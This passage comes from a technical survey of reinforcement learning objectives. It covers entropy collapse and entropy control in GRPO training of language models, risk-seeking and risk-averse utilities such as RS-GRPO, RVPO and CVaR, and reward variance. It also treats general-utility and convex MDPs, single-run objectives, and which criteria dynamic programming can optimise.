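Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by separating the two kinds of update. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained without the negative advantages and at 0.88 without the positive ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, found that the two effects do not cancel in GRPO, even though its advantages average zero, because the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

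A model whose entropy has collapsed gives nearly the same answer each time, so it rarely finds a better one, and GRPO has little difference in scores to learn from. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on up to 400,000 samples. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, was 9.9% after the first 100,000 samples and 9.4% at the end. With their method for controlling entropy, accuracy rose from 13.1% to 16.2% over the same interval.

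Entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that its correlation with average accuracy during training ranged from 0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a programming test. One reason, according to *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), is that entropy can fall because the model has lost valuable ways of solving a problem, or because it has stopped making errors or dropped redundant wording.

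### Why a fixed bonus is hard to set

The obvious and long-established remedy is to add α times the entropy to the objective. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, a bonus with α = 0.01 prevented the collapse, but after about 400 steps the entropy grew out of control and the answers became much longer. Average accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 45.5% for plain GRPO. But the model solved only 50.1% of the 2024 AIME problems at least once in 32 attempts, down from 59.8% with plain GRPO, although an exploration bonus should help most when there are many attempts.

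The size of the vocabulary explains much of this sensitivity. Suppose that one of 100,000 tokens earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The softmax policy, which is optimal for a single choice with an entropy bonus, picks the good token 99.98% of the time at α = 0.05, 18% at α = 0.1 and 0.15% at α = 0.2. With only four tokens, it would still pick the good token 98% of the time at α = 0.2. Errors also accumulate over long answers. Even at α = 0.05, an answer of 1,000 such choices has a 19% chance of containing at least one bad token. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) likewise traces the problem to the many tokens with probabilities near zero, which the entropy gradient pushes up towards a uniform distribution.

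*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, goes further and argues that a constant entropy bonus has no stable setting, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. Its training runs either collapsed or degenerated into noise, depending on the coefficient. Every α has an optimal policy in a fixed finite problem, so a workable coefficient may exist, but these runs show that the workable range can be narrow. According to *STARE* (2026), sampling answers at a higher temperature only delays the collapse.

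### What worked instead

Most of the replacements change which updates the model receives. GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by more than 20% since the model generated the answers. A 20% rise barely changes the probability of a rare token, so Clip-Higher raises the limit to 28%. Clip-Cov limits updates on tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage.

The three research groups also propose methods of their own:

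- Xu and colleagues estimate how much each update would change the entropy. They then strengthen the updates that raise it and weaken those that lower it until the two sums cancel. If the decreases add up to 3 and the increases to 1, they multiply the decreases by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5.
- Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of positive advantages when entropy is below a target, and increase it when entropy is above.
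- Li and colleagues discard answers with positive advantages when entropy is too low and those with negative advantages when it is too high. Their target falls steadily during training.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on each group's mathematics tests.

| Method | Xu and colleagues | Jin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 45.0 | 47.2 |
| Fixed entropy bonus | 47.8 | – | 47.0 |
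| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 44.0 | 47.4 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| The group's own method | 52.4 | 45.7 | 53.5 |

Each group reports the best results for its own method, which is a reason for caution. The first two columns come from the same model and training problems, yet Clip-Higher gains 4.3 points in one and loses 1.0 in the other. Xu and colleagues' gain also does not come entirely from controlling entropy. A version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch of answers reached 50.1%, two-thirds of their improvement over standard GRPO, although its entropy collapsed just as fast. The long run by Li and colleagues is better evidence that entropy control matters, because the advantage over GRPO grew as training went on.

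### Rewarding variance across answers

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, encourage exploration without an entropy term. Their method, RS-GRPO, maximises the exponential utility of the score for each prompt, but with β below zero, so that the model seeks risk. To second order, the objective is the mean score *plus* |β|/2 times its variance. Differentiating the utility gives each answer y the advantage

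A(y) = −(1/β) [e^(−βr(y)) / average of e^(−βr) − 1]

where r(y) is the answer's score and the average runs over the answers to the same prompt. As β approaches zero, this becomes the score minus the average score. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same. For a checker that gives 1 or 0, the advantages are as follows:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Risk-neutral: correct, wrong | β = −2: correct, wrong |
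|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94, −0.06 | 2.14, −0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.38, −0.38 |
| 15 | 0.06, −0.94 | 0.03, −0.43 |

In each row, risk seeking multiplies both advantages by the same factor: 2.28 for the hard prompt, 0.76 for the middling one and 0.46 for the easy one. With right-or-wrong scores, the method therefore changes how much each prompt counts, but not which answers the model should prefer. Here, the hard prompt's weight relative to the easy one rises about fivefold. *CurveRL* (2026) describes the same shift towards prompts with low success rates for all exponential utilities.

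Jiang and colleagues motivate the method differently, with a choice among 100 actions. The policy starts concentrated around an action worth 0.6, while the best action is worth 1. The risk-neutral learner stayed at 0.6, and learners with β of −4 or below reached 1. To see why, suppose a policy picks the action worth 0.6 with probability 0.9, a worthless one with probability 0.099 and the best one with probability 0.001. The average reward is 0.541, so under risk-neutral training the action worth 0.6 has a positive advantage. Because the policy picks it so often, its logit rises much faster than that of the best action, whose probability falls. At β = −20, only the best action has a positive advantage, and its probability rises. However, this problem arises only with intermediate rewards, which a right-or-wrong checker does not give. The gains in mathematics more likely come from the extra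 weight on hard prompts.

RS-GRPO's gains are modest on a single attempt and larger over many. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one of three problem sets, average single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.6% with GRPO to 28.6% with RS-GRPO at β = −2. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 45.3% to 48.3%. Two rival methods that optimise directly for several attempts solved more problems within 32 attempts (49.8% and 51.0%) but were slightly less accurate than GRPO on a single attempt. Across all the models and problem sets, RS-GRPO raised the share solved within 32 attempts by about four points on average.

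RS-GRPO also occasionally failed on some easy problems that GRPO always solved, although more problems went from never solved under GRPO to occasionally solved under RS-GRPO than went the other way. For two of the five models, RS-GRPO still did worse than the untrained model when both had hundreds of attempts. So it narrows a model's range of solutions less than GRPO does, but can still narrow it. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) extends the method to diffusion language models, which reveal a text over several steps, and lets the risk-sensitive advantage depend on the partly revealed text.

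### Penalising variance across scores

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, work at Apple on a problem with a different kind of variance. A single answer often receives several scores, for example for accuracy, completeness and format. If training uses their average, a high score on one criterion can hide a failure on another. A baseline called GDPO first standardises each score across the answers to a prompt and then averages. RVPO replaces that average with

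A = −(1/k) ln[(1/M) Σⱼ e^(−kZⱼ)]

where Z₁, …, Z_M are the standardised scores of one answer and k is positive. This is the formula for risk-averse exponential utility, averaged over the scores of one answer instead of over runs. A small k therefore deducts about k/2 times the variance between the scores from their mean, and a large k brings the result close to the lowest score.

An answer that scores 1 and 1 has the same mean as one that scores 3 and −1, but at k = 2, RVPO gives the first an advantage of 1 and the second an advantage of −0.65.

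This penalty depends on how much an answer's scores differ across criteria, not on the variance of the return. Suppose half of a model's answers score 1 on both of two criteria and the other half score −1 on both. The total varies widely between answers, but RVPO deducts nothing because each answer's two scores agree. If instead half of the answers score 1 and −1 and the other half score −1 and 1, RVPO penalises every answer, even though the total is always zero and so has no variance.

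Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions, with another language model judging each answer against 5 to 17 criteria, and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. At 14 billion parameters, the best checkpoints from five training runs averaged 0.254 for RVPO and 0.207 for GDPO. By the end of training, GDPO had fallen to 0.042 and RVPO only to 0.217.

The comparison with GDPO makes RVPO look somewhat better than it is. Ordinary GRPO, with a single overall score from the judge, reached 0.242 at its best checkpoint, and using the lowest standardised score reached 0.243. RVPO's clearer benefit is that its performance drops less late in training, although at 7 billion parameters GRPO with the overall score ended slightly higher, at 0.160 against 0.152.

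The results also depend heavily on k, which rose from 0.5 to 2 during training. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, this schedule ended at 0.204, while one that started at 1 ended at zero. RVPO cannot distinguish a criterion the model handles badly from one that the judge scores unreliably. When Montero and colleagues replaced the judgements on one criterion with coin flips, RVPO gave that criterion 1.19 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.1 times when using only the lowest score.

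### Training against the worst answers

When a rare harmful answer matters more than the average one, developers can optimise the lower tail of the score distribution. RA-RLHF, a method from 2024, subtracts a penalty from the score for departing from the original model, then maximises the average score of the worst fraction q of answers to each prompt (the CVaR). It needs a separate model for each q. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that takes q as an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution after training.

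Training a model to improve its worst answers can lower its average score across a wider range of answers. In one test, a very small model (70 million parameters) completes film reviews, and each completion is scored from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. An RA-RLHF model trained for the worst 10% of answers averaged 0.66 on its worst 20% and 0.79 on its worst 80%. One trained for the worst 90% averaged 0.29 and 0.89. The adjustable model averaged 0.67 and 0.90 when q was changed to suit each level, although it had trained at neither. Scores vary by about 0.2 between training runs, so its 0.01 lead over the better specialised model at each level means little.

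### When variance helps learning

A penalty on the variance of scores can also slow training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as

(initial variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

Here the variance is in the scores of a model's answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Dividing it by 1,000 multiplies the lower bound on the time by ten. The policy gradient weights each answer by how far its score is above or below the average, so it almost vanishes when all likely answers have nearly the same score. The proof also shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too.

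A reward model can therefore rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a language model slowly. Razin and colleagues built such a reward model by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order. In the first stage of training, it improved a 2.8-billion-parameter language model less than did several reward models that made many ranking errors but spread their scores more widely. Across the reward functions in this experiment, initial reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the early gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. With longer training, the inaccurate reward models lost some of their advantage, since the language model can learn to exploit their errors.

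This variance is a useful signal but not a goal. If a checker marks each answer right or wrong and the model is right with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). It is greatest at p = ½ and zero when the model is always right, so successful training that starts from a low p first raises the variance and then removes it.

The stage of training therefore determines whether a variance term helps. A variance penalty can trap a model that starts with a low p, as in Tamar and colleagues' two-choice task. With the objective p − 2p(1 − p), gradient ascent from any p below 0.25 leads to a model that is always wrong. Reversing the sign fixes this but causes a problem later in training, because the objective p + 2p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.75, where the model gets a quarter of its answers wrong. RS-GRPO avoids both problems because exponential utility always increases with p, even when β is negative.

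RVPO penalises variance among the scores given to a single answer, so it can reduce that variance while leaving large differences between answers for the model to learn from.

Jiang and colleagues tried several schedules for seeking risk early in training and stopping later, but none gave better single-attempt accuracy than a fixed β of −2. A schedule did help for entropy. Li and colleagues found that training with a fixed entropy target became unstable after about 200,000 samples, while a steadily falling target kept improving the model up to 400,000.

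## Non-linear functions of visit frequencies

Per-step variance, action entropy and state entropy are all functions of the visit frequencies d(s,a). A general-utility MDP allows any function of these frequencies as the objective. It keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP but replaces the rewards with a utility F, and the agent looks for the feasible d that maximises F(d). The polytope of feasible frequencies is the same as in the ordinary MDP, because the balance conditions that define it do not involve rewards.

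Ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case, F(d) = Σ r(s,a) d(s,a). *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020) describes several non-linear cases. For example, an agent that imitates a demonstration minimises the KL divergence between its state frequencies and the demonstrator's. An agent with a safety limit maximises its reward minus a penalty that depends on how its expected cost compares with the limit. Return variance is not a function of visit frequencies, because the three coin-flipping policies discussed earlier had the same frequencies but different return variances.

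Most of the theory is about concave utilities. This case is usually called a convex MDP because many papers minimise a convex cost instead.

### Two measures of spread with opposite signs

One state with two actions, which pay 1 and 0, is enough to compare the objectives. Let p be the probability of the first action. The visit frequencies are then p and 1 − p, and the state entropy is always zero because there is only one state. The per-step variance is p(1 − p), so the variance-penalised objective is

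p − λp(1 − p) = (1 − λ)p + λp²

Its second derivative is 2λ, so it is convex in p and highest at one of the ends. It is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, so p = 1 is optimal at every λ. With an entropy bonus at temperature 1, the objective is

p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This objective is concave because its second derivative, −1/[p(1 − p)], is always negative. Its slope, 1 − ln[p/(1 − p)], is zero at p = e/(1 + e), or about 0.73.

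| p | Variance penalty, λ = 2 | Entropy bonus, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.19 |
| 0.73 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The variance penalty therefore lies outside the concave family that covers entropy, because variance is subtracted from the expected reward while entropy is added. Both are concave functions of the frequencies, and here both are zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = ½. Adding either to the expected reward gives a concave objective, while subtracting either gives a convex one.

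Zahavy and colleagues found another pair of objectives that differ only in sign. Both use the average KL divergence between each policy's visit frequencies and those of the policies' mixture. GAIL, an imitation method, reduces this quantity for the agent's and expert's policies, which is a convex MDP. DIAYN, which learns distinct skills, increases it for a set of policies so that each visits different states, which is not a convex MDP.

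The curvature of F determines how far an algorithm can rely on the pseudo-reward, which is the slope of F at the current frequencies. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the pseudo-reward can overestimate the gain from a large step. At p = ½, the slope of the entropy objective is 1, so the tangent predicts that moving to p = 1 would raise the score from 1.19 to 1.69, but the score falls to 1. An agent with a concave objective should therefore take small steps or average its policies.

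A convex function never falls below its tangent, so the agent can switch completely to the best policy for the pseudo-reward without lowering its score. The per-step method of Zhang, Liu and Whiteson does this with the modified reward r − λr² + 2λry, where y is set to the current mean. This reward is the pseudo-reward of the variance-penalised objective.

However, the agent can get stuck at a poor policy. With λ = 2, the slope at p = 0 is −1, so the agent stays there although p = 1 would score higher. If no policy improves on the current one under its pseudo-reward, a concave objective is at its global maximum, but a convex one may be at a poor corner. To be sure of finding the global maximum, an algorithm for the variance penalty has to compare distant corners, as Xia and Ma's search over values of y does.

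### A game between a policy and its rewards

Zahavy and colleagues turn every convex MDP into a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. They start from the fact that a concave function is the minimum of all the flat functions that lie on or above it. With their signs reversed so that the agent maximises, this is

F(d) = min over r of [Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − F\*(r)]

F\*(r) = min over d of [Σ r(s,a) d(s,a) − F(d)]

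F\* is the Fenchel conjugate of F. Each r sets the slopes of an affine function, and −F\*(r) sets its height so that it touches F. Maximising F(d) is therefore a game between two players. The policy player chooses d to maximise the bracketed expression in the first line, and the cost player chooses the rewards r to minimise it. For fixed rewards, F\*(r) is constant, so the policy player solves an ordinary MDP.

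In each round, the cost player chooses rewards on the basis of the policies so far, and the policy player responds with a policy. After K rounds, the algorithm returns the average d̄ of all the visit frequencies. Its accuracy depends on each player's average regret, which is how much better the player would have done per round with the best single choice in hindsight. If the policy player's average regret is at most ε and the cost player's is at most δ, then

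F(d̄) ≥ best possible F − ε − δ

The proof takes three steps:

1. For any rewards, the bracket is at least F(d). A policy player that had used the optimal frequencies in every round would therefore have averaged at least the best possible F. Its actual average is at most ε lower.
2. The bracket is linear in d, so if the cost player had used the same r in every round, its average would equal the bracket at d̄ and r. With the best such r, this is F(d̄).
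3. The actual average is at most δ above F(d̄), so F(d̄) is at most ε + δ below the best possible F.

With standard algorithms for both players, ε and δ shrink as 1/√K.

Many known methods come from particular choices of algorithm for the two players. A cost player that "follows the leader" picks the rewards that would have been best against all the past policies. These rewards are the slope of F at the average frequencies so far, which is the pseudo-reward. A "best response" policy player then completely solves the MDP with those rewards. With state entropy as the utility, this pair is the exploration algorithm of Hazan and colleagues, which repeatedly adds a policy rewarded for reaching rarely visited states. With the squared distance from an expert's frequencies as the cost, it is Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method for learning from demonstrations.

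The same pair of players can solve the two-action problem with the entropy bonus. Suppose the policy player has tried each action once, so p = ½. The first action's pseudo-reward is then higher by 1, and the policy player takes that action in the next two rounds. This brings p to ¾, where the second action's pseudo-reward is higher by 0.10, so the policy player switches to it. After 12 rounds, it has taken the first action nine times. p approaches 0.73, although the policy in each round is deterministic.

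Zahavy and colleagues prove that, for some convex MDPs, no fixed reward function has the same set of optimal frequencies as F. Training a single policy on the final rewards therefore does not work in general. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas maximising entropy may require a random one. In the two-action problem, both actions have the same pseudo-reward at p = 0.73, so training on that fixed reward would not favour p = 0.73 over always taking the second action, which scores 0. The game reaches the optimum only because the rewards keep changing and the algorithm averages the policies.

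The policy player does not have to solve each MDP completely. Zahavy and colleagues show that if it computes a best response from samples, the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error. If it instead makes one update per round with UCRL2, an algorithm that plans as if uncertain transitions were favourable, the number grows as 1/ε². But both results assume that the cost player knows the visit frequencies. Estimating them from new runs in every round would bring the total back to 1/ε³.

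For a non-concave utility, the game gives only a lower bound on the best utility, F(d̄), and an upper bound that comes from the value of the game. With the variance penalty, the conjugate is also hard to compute. Even computing F\*(0) is as hard as the original problem, because F\*(0) is minus the highest possible F.

An opponent can also choose the utility. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy against the worst utility in a given set, since the designer's utility may differ from the one that matters when the policy is used. Reinforcement learning with uncertain rewards and with safety constraints are both special cases of this problem.

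### Following the pseudo-reward

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues do without the inner MDPs and improve a policy directly. A non-linear utility has no Bellman equation and not even a well-defined value function, but it does have a gradient. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the chain rule gives

∇F(d_θ) = Σ r̃(s,a) ∇d_θ(s,a), where r̃(s,a) = ∂F/∂d(s,a)

The right-hand side is the ordinary policy gradient for an agent whose reward is r̃. The agent can therefore compute the pseudo-reward at its current frequencies, hold it fixed for one policy gradient step, and then recompute it. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient in this form. Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating the frequencies, so they obtained the gradient from a second optimisation problem based on the Fenchel conjugate. The error in their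 estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs.

Gradient ascent could still get stuck, because a utility that is concave in the frequencies is generally not concave in θ. In the triangle example of Hazan and colleagues, the entropy dipped between two equally good policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that, despite such dips, every point where the gradient vanishes is a global maximum under certain conditions. Because F is concave, it starts to rise immediately along the straight line from the current frequencies to the best ones, unless the current frequencies are already optimal. If each set of frequencies corresponds to exactly one θ, and θ changes smoothly with the frequencies, the agent can make the same move by changing θ, so the gradient cannot be zero unless the frequencies are optimal.

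The gap to the best utility then shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t exact gradient steps, and exponentially if F is strongly concave. The conditions hold if θ lists every action probability separately and each state has a positive probability of being the starting state. They may fail if the policy is a neural network.

The chain rule also applies to the variance penalty, but the global guarantee does not. For non-concave utilities, Barakat and colleagues prove only that the gradient becomes small. In the two-action problem with λ = 2, the gradient is zero at p = ¼, the worst policy. Gradient ascent from any lower p leads to p = 0, as with the right-or-wrong checker earlier.

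### Large state spaces

Pseudo-rewards for non-linear utilities depend on the visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in a large environment because most states never appear in the data. Frequencies are also harder to estimate than values. A state's value depends on the states that follow it, which the agent sees when it acts, but its frequency depends on all the states that lead to it, and the agent sees only one of these at a time during a run.

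Barakat and colleagues fit a model of the state distribution with m parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed states most probable. They explain why minimising the squared error, the more obvious method, fails. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over N states, while the model doubles the probability of half the states and gives the others zero. The model is badly wrong, but its average squared error is only 1/N², or 10⁻¹² for a million states. Maximum likelihood rules the model out as soon as one of the zero-probability states appears.

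Their bound on the number of samples grows with m instead of the number of states. For a concave utility, it grows as m/ε⁴, provided the model can represent the true frequencies and the policy meets conditions like those of Zhang and colleagues. In tests on learning from demonstrations, counting visits worked fairly well with 100 states, but the fitted model did much better with 1,000 and 10,000.

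These methods do not actively seek out unfamiliar states. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, add exploration and prove how much data is enough. They first assume a bilinear MDP, in which the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

The agent is given φ and ψ, which describe state-action pairs and next states as short lists of numbers. It has to learn only the matrix M, whose size does not depend on the number of states. If ω is the average of φ at one time step, the visit frequency of (s,a) at the next step is π(a|s) ωᵀMψ(s). The agent can therefore compute the pseudo-reward of any pair from estimates of M and ω, without a table of all states.

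In each round, the algorithm estimates M, ω and the pseudo-reward, evaluates the policy with a bonus for poorly explored directions, and makes each action more or less likely according to its estimated value. The first version estimates ω from new runs in every round, and the number of runs it needs grows as 1/ε⁴. The second reuses all earlier runs. Older policies produced most of these runs, so a simple average of φ would be wrong. Instead, the algorithm works backwards through the time steps to predict what the current policy would encounter. This reduces the growth to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many runs instead of 16, but there is an additional error because the algorithm must keep its policies simple. A third version achieves the same rate in linear MDPs, where the agent does not know ψ. For standard rewards, the best comparable methods also have a rate of 1/ε².

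Non-linearity does not have to worsen the dependence on ε, although it affects the constants. In the first version's bound, the number of runs grows with the eighth power of their length. For entropy, the bound also requires smoothing and grows as the smoothing is reduced.

The objective of Lin and colleagues sums a separate utility for each time step, so with entropy as the utility, it rewards unpredictability at each step rather than coverage over a whole run. For example, an agent that starts in a fixed room and walks round a ring of four rooms covers them evenly over time, but its position at each step is certain, so the entropy at each step is zero.

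The results do not extend to per-step variance, because the objective then lacks the required concavity. The proofs also require each pair's pseudo-reward to depend on only a few visit frequencies, but the pseudo-reward for per-step variance contains the mean reward, which depends on all of them.

### The frequencies of a single run

The visit frequencies d are averages over many episodes, but the frequencies d₁ of a single episode are random. Suppose an agent picks one of three rooms uniformly at random at the start of each episode and stays there. On average it visits the rooms equally often, so the entropy of d is ln 3, or about 1.10. But it visits only one room in each episode, so the entropy of d₁ is always zero.

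*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that most work on convex MDPs maximises F(E[d₁]), the utility of the average frequencies, even when what matters is E[F(d₁)], the average utility of a run. The two are equal for a linear utility. For a concave utility, E[F(d₁)] is never higher than F(E[d₁]) and can be much lower.

A variance penalty reverses the inequality. The utility of the average frequencies is then lower than E[F(d₁)] by λ times the variance of the average reward between runs, which Brázdil and colleagues separated from the variance within runs. In the single-coin example, all the variance is between runs, so an agent that maximises E[F(d₁)] incurs no penalty.

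The right objective depends on the application. If an agent pools data from many episodes to learn about its environment, it does not matter that each episode covers only one room. If an investor can run a trading strategy only once, the average over hypothetical repetitions is not much use.

The loss from optimising the wrong objective disappears as the number of runs in the evaluation grows. Mutti and colleagues prove that with n runs of T steps and S states it is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

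4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ) / n)

where L measures how quickly the utility changes with the frequencies. With L = 1, ten steps, three states and δ = 0.05, it takes about 6.4 million runs to bring this bound down to 0.1. The formula shows the trend, but it is too loose to tell a designer how many runs are enough.

### Why memory helps

A convex MDP with the usual objective never requires memory, because memoryless policies can produce all the feasible visit frequencies. Memory can be necessary when the utility applies to each run separately.

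Suppose room B lies between rooms A and C. The agent starts in B and is moved at random to A or C, with equal probability. It then returns to B and chooses A or C itself, for a total of four steps. An agent with memory chooses the room it has not yet seen, so in every run it spends half its time in B and a quarter in each of the other rooms, for an entropy of 1.04. An agent without memory cannot tell which room it has already visited, so it chooses the same one again half the time. A run that repeats a room has an entropy of only 0.69, which lowers the average over runs to 0.87. If the memoryless agent chooses by coin flip, both agents have the same average frequencies, so the usual objective gives both the same score, 1.04.

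The agent with memory does not need to randomise, and this holds in general. Treating each possible history as a state, with a single reward F(d₁) at the end of the run, gives an ordinary MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy that chooses actions according to the history. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) shows that memoryless policies generally fall short of this optimum when the objective is state entropy.

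The number of possible histories, however, grows exponentially with the length of the run. Three rooms and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion sequences of rooms. The agent can save memory by recording only how often it has visited each room, because the order of the visits does not affect the entropy. These counts play the same role as the running total does for return variance. There are only 231 ways to divide 20 visits among three rooms, but more than 10⁵⁸ ways to divide 100 visits among 100 rooms. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the optimal history-dependent policy for state entropy is NP-hard.

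Mutti, De Santi and colleagues built three tiny MDPs, for exploration, risk aversion and imitation, with runs of 5 to 12 steps. They solved each exactly by dynamic programming over histories and compared the result with the best policy for the usual objective in 1,000 runs. In the exploration task, the history-dependent policy visited the states evenly every time, while the other sometimes did not. They chose the tasks to be as simple as possible, so the results show that a gap between the two policies exists but not how large it is in realistic problems.

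For larger problems, the agent can plan as it goes instead of computing a complete policy in advance. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) does this for discounted runs without a fixed end. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from the current history and concentrates on the promising ones. This approach outperformed the paper's baselines.

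Exponential utility fits into this single-run framework even though it is not a function of the average frequencies. The return of a run is a linear function of that run's frequencies, so e^(−βG) is a function of d₁, and its average has the form E[F(d₁)]. The average of any other function of the return has the same form. The agent can then track its total reward so far instead of every visit count, because that total is all the past contributes to the final return.

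## Non-linear functions of the return distribution

Economists call an objective of the form E[f(G)] an expected utility. Examples are the probability that the return exceeds a threshold and the exponential-utility objective without its logarithm. Such an objective is linear in the return distribution even when f is non-linear.

Mean minus variance is not linear in this sense, and neither is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return in the worst fraction τ of runs. For an even chance of 11 or 0, the CVaR is 0 at τ = ½ and rises to the mean, 5.5, at τ = 1. Both criteria are the maximum of a family of expected utilities, one for each number y:

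E[G] − λ Var[G] = max over y of E[G − λ(G − y)²]

CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/τ) E[max(0, y − G)] }

CVaR is a maximum of linear functions of the return distribution, so it is convex. A mixture of two policies therefore never scores higher under CVaR than the better of the two, and the same is true under the variance penalty.

These criteria belong to a family called optimized certainty equivalents, which have the form

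max over y of { y + E[u(G − y)] }

where u is a concave utility function that never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. It is as if the agent could spend an amount y of its uncertain return in advance and then applied u to what remained. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) lists the mean, exponential utility and mean minus variance as special cases. For the last of these, u(t) = t − λt² up to its peak at t = 1/(2λ), and u stays flat after that. The result equals mean minus variance as long as no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ).

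The flat part removes the incentive to decline a free reward. In the two-step example with λ = 3, declining the reward after a lucky start scores 1 under both objectives. Always taking it scores 0.75 under the ordinary variance penalty and 1.08 under the flattened version.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, studied which criteria dynamic programming can optimise exactly when runs have a fixed length and rewards are not discounted. They analysed an idealised algorithm that stores the whole distribution of the remaining return for each state and action, works backwards from the last step, and picks the action whose distribution scores highest. They proved that, among criteria that vary continuously with the distribution, this algorithm finds the best policy in every MDP only for expected return,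 exponential utility, and criteria that rank distributions the same way as one of these.

The proof starts with two conditions that the criterion has to meet:

- **Independence.** If the agent prefers distribution A to B, it must still prefer A after mixing each of them with the same distribution C in the same proportions. The algorithm chooses between A and B in one state without considering what would have happened if chance had led to another state.
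- **Translation.** Adding the same constant to every return must not reverse a preference, because the algorithm chooses without knowing how much reward the agent has already collected.

By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous criterion that satisfies independence ranks distributions by some expected utility E[f(G)]. Translation then determines the shape of f. Let φ(h) be the certain payment that is worth as much as a fair coin toss between 0 and h. Adding x to every outcome must preserve this tie, so

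f(x + φ(h)) = ½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h)

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives φ′(0) = ½ and f″(x) = 4φ″(0) f′(x). The ratio f″/f′ is therefore constant. If it is zero, f is a straight line. Otherwise f is an exponential, and the ratio is −β.

Mean minus variance satisfies translation, because adding a constant shifts the mean without changing the variance, but it violates independence. In the earlier example with λ = 3, a guaranteed reward of 3 scored higher than an even gamble on 4 or 6, but it scored lower when each option was replaced by a coin toss between that option and a reward of 5.

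CVaR violates independence too. At τ = ½, a certain 5 scores 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0 scores 0. If a coin toss first decides whether the agent gets 20 instead, the worst half of the runs are those without the 20. They average 5 with the certain payment and 5.5 with the gamble, so the preference reverses. The probability of exceeding a threshold satisfies independence but violates translation, since the better choice can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected.

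The theorem limits optimisation more than evaluation. For a fixed policy, recursions for the mean and the second moment give the variance exactly. No such finite set of recursions is known for CVaR, but an algorithm can approximate each distribution by N equally likely values. Marthe and colleagues prove that the error in the CVaR is then at most H²Δ/(2Nτ), where H is the number of steps and Δ the range of a single reward. For 70 coin tosses with rewards of 0 or 1, N = 1,000 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 24.5, which is large for a return between 0 and 70. In their test, the error grew with the square of the number of steps but was several times smaller than the bound.

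With discounting, a preference between return distributions must also stay the same when every return is multiplied by γ. Exponential utility does not meet this condition, so its best policy can change with time.

### Adding the running total

If the state includes the running total, the agent knows how much it has collected and the translation condition is no longer necessary. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* calls this number the stock. It can start at any value c₀, and without discounting each reward simply adds to it. The algorithm, distributional value iteration, repeats three steps for every pair of state s and stock c:

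1. For each action, combine the distribution of the next reward with the stored distributions for the states and stocks that may follow.
2. Add c to every outcome and compute the score of the resulting distribution.
3. Store the distribution of the highest-scoring action, without the added c.

If a task lasts at most H steps and the score satisfies a form of independence that the paper calls indifference to mixtures, the policy is optimal after H rounds. Every expected utility satisfies this condition, so the algorithm can optimise any of them when there is no discounting. So do a few other criteria, such as one that equals 1 if the return is never negative and 0 otherwise.

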